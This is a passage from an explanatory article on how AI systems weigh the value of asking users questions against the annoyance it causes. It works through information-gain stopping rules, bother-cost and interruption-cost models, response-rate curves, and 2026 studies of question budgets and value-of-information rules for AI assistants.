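| One | 90% | 0.211 bits | +0.011 | Ask |
| Two that agree | 98.8% | 0.030 bits | −0.170 | Stop |
| Two that conflict | 50% | 0.531 bits | +0.331 | Ask |

The second question gains less information because its answer is easier to predict. The probability that the person repeats their first choice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which gives an entropy of 0.680 bits. Subtracting the 0.469 bits due to the person's own errors leaves a gain of 0.211 bits. If the second answer contradicts the first, the two cancel out and another question is worth asking. The system asks 2.4 questions on average and reaches the right conclusion 98.8% of the time.

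The proof relies on answers overlapping in what they reveal. Because of this overlap, a fixed list of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if the system asked it now. If even the best question is worth less than its cost, so is every question on the list, and asking them all would be a loss. If the best question is worth at least its cost, asking it does no harm.

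### Assumptions behind the theorem

The proof covers lists of questions fixed in advance, but a real system can choose its second question based on the first answer. A sequence of questions can therefore be worth asking even if no single question would be worth asking on its own.

Suppose an assistant's user writes either letters or code and prefers either short or long answers, with all four combinations equally likely. The assistant can ask which kind of work the user does, and the reply is right 90% of the time. It can also show a short and a long letter, or a short and a long program, and have the user choose. The user picks the length they prefer if the examples match their work and picks at random if they don't. Each question costs 0.6 bits.

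Asking about the user's work gains 0.531 bits, and either comparison gains 0.5 bits. Each question costs 0.6, so under the rule the assistant asks nothing. But if it asks about the work first and then shows the matching comparison, the second question gains 0.9 bits, and the two together gain 1.431 bits for a cost of 1.2. Asking nothing was therefore the wrong decision, even though every question had the same fixed cost.

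The 2019 paper also claimed that picking the best question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) dropped this claim in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* because it doesn't hold when later questions depend on earlier answers. They kept the stopping theorem with essentially the same proof, although the example above shows that it has the same weakness.

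The theorem also assumes that a question costs the same whenever the system asks it. If the cost rises with each request, the theorem is still a sound basis for deciding to stop, because the rise only lowers the net value of later questions. It is a less reliable basis for deciding to ask, because each request makes the next one more costly. Suppose the first request costs 0.2 bits and the second 0.5. Today's best question would gain 0.25 bits, and tomorrow's would gain 0.531. Under the rule, the system asks both, for a total net value of 0.081 bits. Asking only tomorrow's question would have a net value of 0.331 bits.

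The cost can also fall from one question to the next. If a user has to read a long document before the first question but not the second, the first might cost 0.6 bits and the second 0.1. In the speed and caution example, two questions would then gain 0.742 bits for a total cost of 0.7, but the rule would never select the first one.

The method also assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's preferences, not on what they answered before, so it leaves out fatigue. If the system assumes 90% reliability but a tired person manages only 70%, it will still stop with 98.8% confidence once one hypothesis is two answers ahead, but it will be right only 84.5% of the time. At 70% reliability, the first question would have gained only 0.119 bits, less than a cost of 0.2, so the system should not have asked it.

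A system could learn how reliable each person is along with their preferences, though Bıyık and colleagues say this takes much more computation. Preferences can also change during a session. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) models people who switch between moods because of what they have just seen, such as a driver who loses patience when another car cuts in. A similar model might represent irritation with the questions themselves.

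### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method in four simulations: an abstract system of equations, a car on a road, a machine that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm. Each had 100 simulated people with random preferences and 500,000 possible questions for the system to choose from. In all four, the system learned preferences faster with information gain than with volume removal, with or without an "About Equal" button. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on. Random questions produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so much of the difference came from the difficulty of volume removal's questions.

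The simulated people chose answers using the formula the system assumed, but real people may not. In the user study, 15 people took part in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 watched a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced each question.

| Result for information gain, compared with volume removal | Driving | Tossing | Robot arm |
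|---|---|---|---|
| Questions rated easier | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) |
| Fewer questions with options people couldn't tell apart | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.005) | No significant difference |
| Learned behaviour closer to what people wanted | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good. Because participants judged both methods blind, the result is reasonable evidence that people find the questions easier. But the researchers first had participants rank the features by importance to encourage consistent answers. Someone interrupted while using a product doesn't get this preparation.

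Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only on simulated people. In the user study, everyone answered a fixed number of questions. They set the cost by finding the point at which learning levelled off for one simulated group of 100, then applied that cost to another 100. The system stopped close to the point with the highest total net value. This shows that the rule can find a sensible stopping point given a suitable cost, but the cost they used wasn't based on how annoyed people get.

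Computing a better question can add to the burden. In a separate study, Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people teach a robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 questions chosen by volume removal. People preferred the second way but didn't find it significantly easier. Several complained about the wait, which was roughly 45 seconds per question, or more than 11 minutes in total.

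Combining a demonstration with questions can also reduce the number of requests. In simulations, a system that started with one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a system without one did from 20 to 35. The demonstrations were close to ideal because a computer generated them, so a person's clumsier demonstration would probably save fewer questions.

The same paper also cites later research in which easy questions could mislead people into thinking the robot hadn't understood what it had already learned. A user who thinks their earlier answers were ignored may be less willing to give another.

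### Measuring effort and dividing by it

Most older active learning methods assumed that every label costs the same. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) tested this assumption on a task where people label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Long sentences take longer, so they timed annotators in a user study and used the results to estimate the hours needed for any set of sentences. They found that the best way to choose sentences depended on how they measured cost.

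Active learning cut the estimated annotation time needed for the system to label 96.5% of words correctly by 77%, compared with choosing sentences at random. The estimate covers working time but not boredom or annoyance. It also came from a formula, so it may not match how long annotators would take over a full day.

A developer who has measured how long each question takes can subtract that time from the information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues do with their cost. The developer can also divide the information gain by the time and choose the question with the most information per second. The two methods can favour different questions. In the table, a thumbs rating takes 2 seconds and a comparison of two long answers takes 100. The information gains are invented.

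| | Thumbs rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.05 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Gain minus time, at 0.002 bits per second | 0.046 | 0.3 |
| Gain minus time, at 0.005 bits per second | 0.04 | 0 |
| Gain divided by time | 0.025 bits per second | 0.005 bits per second |

Dividing the information gained by the cost favours the thumbs rating, however much a second of the rater's time is worth. Subtracting the cost favours the comparison at the lower value of a second and the thumbs rating at the higher value.

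Dividing makes sense when a developer has a fixed amount of a person's time and plenty of useful questions to fill it, which is roughly the case for an annotator on a paid shift. But if a user will tolerate only one interruption, a two-second question that reveals almost nothing is a poor choice, even if its information per second is high. Dividing could account for this if the cost included the interruption as well as the answering time. If an interruption were as bad as 30 extra seconds, the comparison would score higher, at 0.0038 bits per second against 0.0016 for the thumbs rating.

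Dividing information by cost also provides no natural stopping point, because the ratio stays positive as long as there is anything left to learn. The developer has to add a budget or a minimum ratio. If information and cost are in the same unit, a minimum ratio of 1 leads to the same decision about whether to ask a particular question as subtraction does, because both rules require the gain to exceed the cost.

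### Paying to observe a reward

A system may gain bits that never affect what it does. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, measure the benefit of a question by the system's later performance instead. Their system takes an action at each step and can pay a fixed cost to learn how good the result was. It tries to maximise:

total reward − total cost of asking

The system earns the reward whether or not it pays to see it. Krueger and colleagues mention feedback from a web application's users as a case where seeing the reward might be expensive. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, also treat the human labour needed to provide rewards as a significant cost.

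In this setting, a question can be worthless even if its answer is very uncertain and its expected information gain is high. Every chess game starts from the same position, so a judgement of it is of no use to a chess program. Likewise, a chatbot company has little use for users' opinions of a legal notice it has to display.

When a system must choose between several actions with unknown average rewards, Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. Whenever the system doesn't ask, it learns nothing and has less time left to use a later answer. This argument assumes that people's preferences don't change.

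Calculating when to stop is hard, and a system that looks only one question ahead stops too early. In the speed and caution example, the system picks the right hypothesis 90% of the time after one answer. A second answer alone won't improve that figure, because the system keeps its choice if the answers agree and can only guess if they conflict. But with two more answers, it can follow the majority of three and be right 97.2% of the time. Under a rule that looks only one question ahead, the second question therefore has no benefit, although its information gain is 0.211 bits.

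Krueger and colleagues therefore propose an approximate rule that estimates how many observations it would take for the second-best action to overtake the best. The system requests another observation only if the cost of that many observations is low enough compared with the expected loss from committing to an action now. In simulations with 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the alternatives but was more robust to different costs. The experiments involved no people, and the researchers describe them as limited.

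The number of steps strongly affects how many questions seem worthwhile. In one simulation, the two best actions had average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. Choosing the worse one for all 10,000 steps would lose 2,000 points, which equals the penalty for 40 observations even at 50 points each. An AI company may use one person's answer to improve responses for millions of others. If it adds up the benefits to all of them, almost any question will seem worth asking, while the person interrupted bears most of the annoyance.

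### Bits and annoyance have no common unit

The main objection to subtracting the cost is that information gain is measured in bits and annoyance isn't. Someone has to decide how many bits an interruption is worth, and the result depends heavily on that decision. In the speed and caution example, different choices lead to anywhere from zero to nearly four questions.

| Cost per question | Average number of questions | Chance of reaching the right conclusion |
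|---|---|---|
| 0.6 bits | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 bits | 1 | 90% |
| 0.2 bits | 2.4 | 98.8% |
| 0.02 bits | 3.7 | 99.9% |

When the cost assigned to a question rises from 0.2 to 0.25 bits, the average number of questions falls by more than half. It's hard to see what evidence could show that the cost of an interruption is 0.2 bits rather than 0.25.

Bits are also an imperfect measure of the benefit. Learning whether someone likes bullet points can yield as many bits as learning whether they want medical warnings, though the second matters more. Krueger and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the benefit in reward, but a designer would still have to express annoyance in units of reward.

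A fair defence of the method is that every limit on questions involves a similar judgement. A company that allows three requests a week has implicitly decided that the fourth isn't worth the bother, and a formula at least makes it put a figure on that bother. But a company with no independent way to set the figure will probably adjust it until the number of requests seems acceptable. The company is then really choosing the limit on requests, and the formula mainly helps it choose which questions to ask.

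## How annoyance builds up with repeated requests

The tenth request in an hour is likely to annoy a person more than the first, and a request during a meeting more than one during a coffee break. A fixed annoyance penalty doesn't account for either difference. Bıyık and colleagues let the penalty depend on how many similar questions a person has already seen, but leave the designer to decide how. Researchers who study interruptions have proposed formulas for this, and some have asked people how bad an interruption is for them.

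### The bother cost of one more request

The most detailed formula comes from the computer scientists Michael Fleming, Michael Cheng and Robin Cohen, who wanted software that works alongside people to decide when to ask them for help. Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, sets out the successive versions. In all of them, the system weighs the cost of asking against what it stands to gain. In Fleming and Cohen's version, the gain is:

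benefit of asking = P(the user responds) × (expected result with an answer − expected result without one)

Each feedback request burdens the user with the time the exchange takes and the annoyance it causes. The system gains only if the user responds, but the burden applies either way. If users answer 2% of requests, the benefit of an answer has to be more than 50 times the burden of a request for asking to be worthwhile.

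Fleming's bother cost gives more weight to recent and difficult questions than to old and easy ones, and less to any question if the user is willing to help. Cheng's later version also includes what the user is doing at the time:

bother cost = u × a × b + F(bother so far)

- **Kind of request (b).** Cheng suggests 5 for an easy request, 10 for a medium one and 20 for a hard one. Stating a preference is usually easier than deciding on a plan.
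- **Unwillingness (u).** This is 0.5 for a willing user, 1 for a neutral one and 2 for an unwilling one.
- **Attention (a).** This is 0.75 if the user is relaxed, 1 if neutral and 1.25 if busy.
- **Bother so far.** The system adds up b for every earlier request, after multiplying each by 0.9 for every unit of time that has passed since.
- **The effect of that record (F).** The system raises the bother so far to the power of 0.75 for a willing user, 1 for a neutral one and 1.25 for an unwilling one.

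For example, a chatbot wants an unwilling, busy user to compare two answers, which we can count as a medium request. The user made another comparison six minutes ago and gave an easy thumbs rating 12 minutes ago. If one unit of time is six minutes, the calculation is:

1. The new request alone costs 2 × 1.25 × 10 = 25.
2. The bother so far is 10 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.81 = 13.05.
3. Raising 13.05 to the power of 1.25 gives 24.8.
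4. The bother cost is 25 + 24.8 = 49.8.

If the chatbot waits an hour and finds the same user relaxed, the annoyance from the new request alone falls to 15 and the effect of the earlier ones falls to 6.6. The total is 21.6, less than half as much.

The next table shows what happens if the chatbot asks for a comparison every six minutes while the user's attention is neutral.

| Request | Bother so far | Cost, willing user | Cost, neutral user | Cost, unwilling user |
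|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2nd | 9 | 10.2 | 19 | 35.6 |
| 5th | 31.0 | 18.1 | 41.0 | 93.0 |
| 10th | 55.1 | 25.2 | 65.1 | 170.2 |

The tenth request annoys a willing user five times as much as the first, and an unwilling user 8.5 times as much. At this pace, the accumulated annoyance would never exceed 90, because annoyance from old requests fades as new ones arrive.

One weakness is that attention affects only the cost of the new request. A comparison from ten minutes ago adds the same amount to the record whether the user was busy or relaxed at the time. By the tenth request, asking a neutral user when they are relaxed instead of busy lowers the cost only from 67.6 to 62.6. It's hard to see why good timing should matter so little after nine requests.

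Fleming's original formula uses a willingness score, w, from 0 to 10:

bother cost = (10 − w) + (1 − α^B) / (1 − α), where α = 1.26 − 0.05w

Here B is the bother so far, including the new request. If B doubles from 10 to 20, the cost for the least willing user rises from 45 to 397. For the most willing user, it rises from 3.9 to 4.1 and can never exceed 4.2, however many requests they get. In Cheng's version, doubling the bother so far multiplies its effect on an unwilling user by only 2.4. The two formulas express the same idea but give very different results when a system keeps asking an unwilling user.

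Fleming chose his numbers to produce curves that rise steeply for unwilling users and level off for willing ones, and Cheng offered his as possible values, so neither set is an estimate of how annoyed people get. Jung, and later *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother* (Cohen, Jung and colleagues, 2011), applied the approach to hospital emergency rooms, where a system must decide which specialist to call. Both tested it on simulated patients and staff, which can show what follows from the formula but not whether it matches how doctors feel.

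In the hospital example, each specialist has a separate record, so the system can ask a colleague instead of someone who has already had many calls. An AI company could spread its requests across users in the same way. It would need one record per person covering every kind of request, because pop-up surveys and side-by-side comparisons both add to the same user's annoyance.

### What an interruption costs at a given moment

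Cheng's formula has only three levels of attention, and somebody has to tell the system which one applies. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, tried to infer the user's state from what the computer could observe. Their 2003 paper from Microsoft Research defines the expected cost of interruption as an average over the states the user might be in:

expected cost of interruption = sum over states of P(state, given the evidence) × cost of this interruption in that state

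The states include concentrating alone, talking in the office, giving a presentation, driving and being available. The evidence includes typing, the application in use, the calendar, and sound and video from the room. The researchers estimated the costs by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each state.

In a hypothetical case, a user is 60% likely to be concentrating, when an alert costs $2, 30% likely to be in conversation, when it costs $1, and 10% likely to be free, when it costs nothing. The expected cost of an alert is then $1.50. The cost also depends on the form of the interruption. In an example from the paper, a phone call has the highest expected cost and a small, silent on-screen alert the lowest.

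Bits and annoyance have no common unit. Putting annoyance in dollars partly solves this problem, provided that the company can also put a dollar value on an answer. But nobody in the study had to pay, so the dollar amounts may be no more reliable than survey respondents' statements about whether they would take part next time, which poorly predicted what they did.

To test the predictions, Horvitz and Apacible recorded two people in their offices for about five hours each. The two people then watched the videos and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. For this test, the researchers skipped the detailed states and trained a model to predict the three levels directly for every two-second period.

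| Basis of the prediction | Correct for person 1 | Correct for person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common level | 53% | 37% |
| Own model, computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Own model, all evidence | 73% | 64% |
| The other person's model | 32% | 28% |
| One model trained on three people, including these two | 55% | 66% |

The personal models clearly did better than guessing, but the test was lenient. The researchers chose the test periods at random from the same recordings they used for training. Person 1 changed level only 202 times in 9,384 periods, so almost every test period came seconds before or after a training period with the same label. The model might do worse on a new day.

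Using one person's model for the other was worse than guessing. The combined model did better, but it was trained on data from the same people it was tested on, so this doesn't show it would work for a stranger. A company would therefore need labels from each new user, and asking someone to label hours of video is a much bigger imposition than asking for a rating. Most chatbots also have much less data to work with than this system did, because they can't access the user's other applications.

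The expected cost of interruption also has no term for earlier requests. A developer could combine the two approaches by adding Cheng's record of previous requests to the predicted cost of the new one.

### Waiting for a free moment

If a user is busy, the system can often wait. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achloptas and Horvitz) analyses a policy called bounded deferral, which holds back a message until the user becomes free or a deadline arrives, whichever comes first. If the user becomes free before the deadline, the only loss is the delay. Otherwise the system interrupts the user, and the loss includes the delay and the interruption.

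The best deadline depends on how fast the message loses value and how soon the user is likely to be free. In the simplest case, a busy user has the same chance of becoming free in every second, λ. Waiting one more second is then worthwhile as long as:

value lost per second of delay < λ × cost of interrupting

If busy periods last 43 seconds on average, λ is 1/43. With an interruption cost of $1, each extra second of waiting saves about 2.3 cents. A feedback request rarely loses value that fast, so the system should wait until the user is free.

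The answer changes if the value drops suddenly, for example because the user is about to close the chat. The system then finds the first moment when the loss per second from waiting reaches λ times the loss from interrupting. It either uses that moment as a deadline or waits as long as it takes, whichever has the lower expected loss.

The 43-second average comes from 4,803 busy periods that Achloptas and Horvitz recorded among 113 people at their organisation over three working days. Most ended within one or two minutes. If the chance of becoming free were constant, only about 6% would last longer than two minutes. A request is more likely to arrive during a long busy period than a short one, so given how much the periods varied, the average wait would be about 53 seconds rather than half of 43.

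These figures may make people look more available than they were. Participants had written rules that defined "busy" by the application in use and whether anyone was talking, so someone who briefly left a report to look up a fact in a browser might count as free. People also differed widely in the earlier office recordings, where one person's high-cost periods averaged 21 seconds and the other's 202.

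Bounded deferral would suit a rating or a survey about a whole session, which can wait until the user finishes a task. It doesn't suit a side-by-side comparison, because the user needs one of the answers immediately. It also doesn't reduce the number of requests. If three requests wait for the same free moment, the user may get all three at once.

### When the other party benefits

Kamar and Grosz (2007), in *Applying MDP Approaches for Estimating Outcome of Interaction in Collaborative Human-Computer Settings*, consider an interruption's combined effect on the person and the system. It slows the person down but may help the system enough to make up for that. They warn that if the system misjudges how useful an interruption is, the person may refuse it, and then it has no benefit.

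In *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013) tested how people respond to such requests. Each of 26 participants played a series of ten-round board games with a partner that couldn't see its own target. The partner could ask where the target was, but if the participant agreed to tell it, both lost a turn. The two shared a score, and participants' pay depended on it. The partner was always a computer, although the researchers sometimes told participants it was a person.

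The table shows how often people agreed, depending on how much the interruption would change the shared score.

| Effect on shared score | "Computer", round 3 | "Computer", round 7 | "Person", round 3 | "Person", round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16% | 41% | 0% | 44% |
| +1.0 | 27% | 81% | 72% | 100% |
| +3.5 | 91% | 79% | 91% | 88% |
| +6.0 | 91% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

People usually agreed to a request if the gain was large, whether they thought a person or a computer was asking. If the gain was small, they were more willing to help when they thought it was a person. They also agreed to more of the doubtful requests in later rounds, when answering did less harm to their own half of the task. They gave more weight to their own results than to their partner's, even though only the shared score affected their pay.

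This is a problem for a company that justifies its requests by adding up the benefits to all its users. If people discount a partner's gains even when they share in those gains, they will probably discount strangers' gains more. Showing users a clear benefit might help.

The researchers allowed only one request per game to reduce the influence of earlier requests on the response, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to repeated requests. But they warn that a navigation system that interrupts constantly may irritate drivers until they ignore it or turn it off.

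### A robot that asks every turn

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) studied constant questions in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*. They had 24 people teach a robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "house" with a pink triangle on top of a square. Participants showed the robot an arrangement and said whether it was an example. The robot could then ask them to swap one piece and label the result, but participants could decline.

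Each person taught the robot in four ways. In one, the robot never asked questions, and in another, it asked after every label. In the third, it asked only when it had just received an unhelpful example or when most arrangements could teach it nothing new, and in the fourth, only when the person invited a question.

The robot learned better with any of the three questioning styles than without questions, and people preferred a robot that asked questions. Some found constant questions the easiest way to teach, because they didn't have to think of examples. Others felt "bombarded by questions" or pushed to the side of the process. Between the two more restrained styles, two-thirds preferred the one that let them invite the questions themselves.

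People answered a larger share of the robot's questions when it asked every turn, though the researchers had expected a smaller share. One likely reason is that its questions were more often pointless in the restrained styles. The robot could ask for only one piece to change at a time, so it sometimes needed a useless intermediate step, and people noticed. However, among questions that would have taught it something, people declined a larger share when it asked every turn.

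That second result fits the idea that constant questions wear people out, but it's weak evidence. Participants taught a different arrangement under each questioning style, so the arrangements may explain part of the difference. They had also come to teach a robot and had nothing else to do, whereas in everyday use the teacher may be busy with another task. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) presents a learning method for teachers who are busy. The robot requests attention only where it has little information and is uncertain what feedback the teacher would give.

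Cakmak and colleagues' results suggest that a company could lose answers by asking pointless questions as well as by asking too many. They are also consistent with the experience-sampling experiments, in which more frequent questionnaires didn't reduce the share that people completed. A company would therefore need to test whether more frequent requests lower its response rate rather than assume that they do.

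### When more requests bring fewer answers

If the response rate does fall as requests increase, annoyance limits how much feedback a company gets, and not only how comfortable its users are. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. If a user gets n requests a month, the chance that they answer any one of them is:

P(answer) = 0.3 × e^(−0.1n)

The expected number of answers is n times this chance.

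| Requests a month | Chance of answering each | Expected answers | Requests without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.2% | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 11.0% | 1.10 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 4.1% | 0.81 | 19.2 |

Raising requests from 10 to 20 per user per month reduces the total number of answers by more than a quarter. A company with a million users would send 10 million more requests a month and get about 290,000 fewer answers.

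To find the peak, we can calculate how much one more request adds:

change in expected answers per extra request = 0.3 × e^(−0.1n) × (1 − 0.1n)

This is zero at n = 1/0.1, or 10 requests. Up to that point, an additional request adds more responses than it loses by making the user less likely to answer the others, and beyond it the loss is larger. The position of the peak depends only on how fast the response rate falls, not on the starting rate of 30%. If the 0.1 were 0.02, the peak would be at 50 requests, and if it were 0.2, at five.

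A company that cares about annoyance for its own sake should stop well before the peak. Doubling the requests from five to ten yields only 21% more answers, and near the peak another request adds almost no answers but still bothers the user. If the company considers one request as bad as losing 0.05 answers, the best number is seven a month.

The expected number of answers may also start rising again after it peaks. If a few people answer however often the company asks, the response rate might level off at 2% instead of falling towards zero. In a version of the model with that floor, expected answers fall from 1.23 at 10 requests to 1.16 at 20, but reach 2.00 at 100. Most of those 2.00 answers would come from unusually patient users, which could make nonresponse bias worse, and everyone else would get more than three requests a day.

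The model leaves out people who permanently turn off requests. If each request had a 1% chance of making a user opt out, that user would receive 100 requests on average before opting out, regardless of how often they were sent. Those requests would last 20 months at five a month, or five months at 20 a month. Asking more often would therefore bring answers sooner, but not more of them. If it also raised the chance that each request made the user opt out, it would reduce the total number of answers.

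### Measuring the decline

To estimate the curve, a company would have to vary the number of requests itself, for example by randomly assigning users to receive 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 a month, with the same kind of question and the same timing rules. Ordinary usage records could be misleading because people who use a product more tend to see more requests and may also be more willing to answer them.

To measure how annoyance builds up, a company would need to record the requests each person saw, their answers and dismissals, and whether they turned off requests or left the product. It would also need to count the people who left, because otherwise the group with the most requests would look more patient than it is. The group with no requests would show how many people leave anyway.

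The test should also last several months, since irritation may build up slowly and novelty can raise the response rate at first. Repeating a few questions would show whether people who still answer have become careless.

If the response rate falls exponentially as requests increase, two groups are enough for a first estimate of the rate of decline. For example, if people answer 18.2% of requests at five a month and 11.0% at ten, that rate is ln(18.2/11.0)/5, or about 0.1. More groups are needed to tell whether the curve has that shape or levels off.

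It is unclear whether anyone has published a curve for AI feedback showing how the response rate changes with the number of requests. The rates for Google's and Meta's optional buttons can't be used to draw one, because there is no count of requests to compare with the answers. The experience-sampling experiments varied the number of requests, but only among people who had signed up to be asked.

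## Tests of question limits in AI assistants

Two studies from 2026 test how AI assistants should limit their questions. The assistants in these studies ask questions to complete a user's task, such as exchanging an order, rather than to collect training data. Even so, the studies are probably the most direct recent measurements of how much an AI's questions burden people, although only one had people judge that burden.

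### Value of information

An assistant that has to book a flight may not know whether the user minds a stopover, so it can either ask or guess. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that it should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its decision by more than the question costs:

net value of a question = expected utility after the answer − expected utility now − cost of the question

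Utility is a score for how well the outcome suits the user. The expected utility now is the average score of the best action the assistant could take on its current beliefs. To calculate the expected utility after the answer, the assistant finds its best action for each possible answer and averages the scores, giving more weight to more likely answers. The value of information is the difference between these two expected utilities.

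Suppose an assistant must choose between two equally likely options and can ask a question whose answer is right 90% of the time. Asking raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90%. If the right choice is worth 1 point, the value of information is 0.4 points, and if it is worth 10 points, the value is 4. If asking deducts 0.5 points, the question is worth asking only in the second case. The expected information gain is 0.531 bits in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how many points the right choice is worth.

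Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, that information gain can favour questions irrelevant to the task. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can matter because it gives permission, as when an assistant asks whether it may place an order.

In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model estimates everything in the formula except the cost and the points for a good outcome:

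1. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It considers a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. It predicts how likely each answer is and how its beliefs would change.
4. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

Like other rules that look only one question ahead, the method can stop asking questions too early. The researchers call it "parameter-free" because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but they chose the penalty for asking a question themselves and didn't measure how much the questions bothered anyone.

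### Four tasks with different stakes

Dong and colleagues tested the method with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks:

- **Guessing an animal.** The assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals. A correct guess earns 1 point.
- **Diagnosing a patient.** It asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 15 diseases, based on real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points.
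- **Recommending a flight.** It sees five of a user's past choices and predicts which of three new flights the user would prefer.
- **Shopping online.** It gets a vague request, such as "buy a t-shirt", and has to find the product the user has in mind.

The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to stop once the model reached a certain confidence, or to let the model decide when to ask. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was demanding because the researchers tried several fixed numbers and confidence thresholds and used whichever worked best.

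The count seems to include some small losses as matches. When each question took 0.01 points off the score, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the rule on the two guessing tasks combined, but 14.40 when it always asked 20 questions about an animal and 10 about a patient.

The clearest losses came when questions were expensive. The next table shows combined scores on the guessing tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

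| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

An assistant with accurate estimates would ask only when it expected a net benefit, so on average it should never do worse than asking nothing. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to protect easily annoyed users, whom the high penalties are meant to represent.

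The value-of-information rule responded to the stakes. In one animal guessing game, the assistant using it stopped after 8 questions, while the assistant that waited for 90% confidence asked 17. Both guessed correctly. In one medical case, the assistant with the 90% threshold stopped after 9 questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the one using the value-of-information rule asked 13 and got it right. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the idea.

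Raising the penalty for asking did not reliably make models ask fewer questions. When it rose from 0.01 to 0.05 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its average number of animal questions from 8.5 to 4.2, but GPT-4.1's average fell only from 11.8 to 11.5.

### A question budget and an attention cost

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler control, a question budget that limits the assistant to a fixed number of messages with optional questions per task (one, two or three). The assistant is told the limit. Once it has used up the budget, the software blocks further questions and tells it to continue with the information it has. Questions that company rules require, such as identity checks, don't count toward the budget.

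To compare conversations, the researchers also calculated an attention cost:

attention cost = sum over optional messages of [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Every message costs 1 unit. The first surcharge depends on r, a readability score from 0 to 20, and the second on v, a score from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile the question is. A language model assigns both scores. A question gets a high value only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1.4 units. The same question would cost 2.2 units if the user had already answered it and its value were 0.

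The main experiment tested eight models in four domains: online shopping, and customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Another language model played the users, who revealed details only when asked. The table shows average results, with task reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Some figures are simple calculations from the published averages.

| Question limit | Cut in attention cost | Task reward | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
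|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The "total reward kept" column makes the limits look better than they are, because an assistant that asks nothing already gets 72% of the reward. Questions added 14 points, and limiting the assistant to one question lost about half of that gain.

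However, the questions that unlimited assistants asked beyond a limit of three earned only 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, compared with an average of 3.5 for all their questions. A user who would give up more than about 2 points of reward to avoid one unit of cost is therefore better off with the limit. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know how much users would give up, so they don't set a single rate for trading results against annoyance.

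A limit on messages also encourages assistants to put several questions in one message. With a limit of one, 64% of optional messages contained more than one question, up from 53% without a limit. The number of individual questions still fell by 68%, so this offset little of the reduction. The exempt questions offset more of it. Users received more than three of them per task, and if each counts as one unit, the reductions shrink to 38%, 27% and 17%.

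The best limit depends on the task. In online shopping, a limit of one message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because the user could answer with several requirements at once. In the other three domains, it kept only 20–35%. A limit of three increased the demand on users' attention in shopping by 10%, apparently because some models asked more when their instructions mentioned a limit.

The gain from optional questions also depends on the model. In telecoms, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 optional questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Astra also sent nearly 12 exempt messages per task, so it still interrupted its users often.

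### Checking what the user has already said

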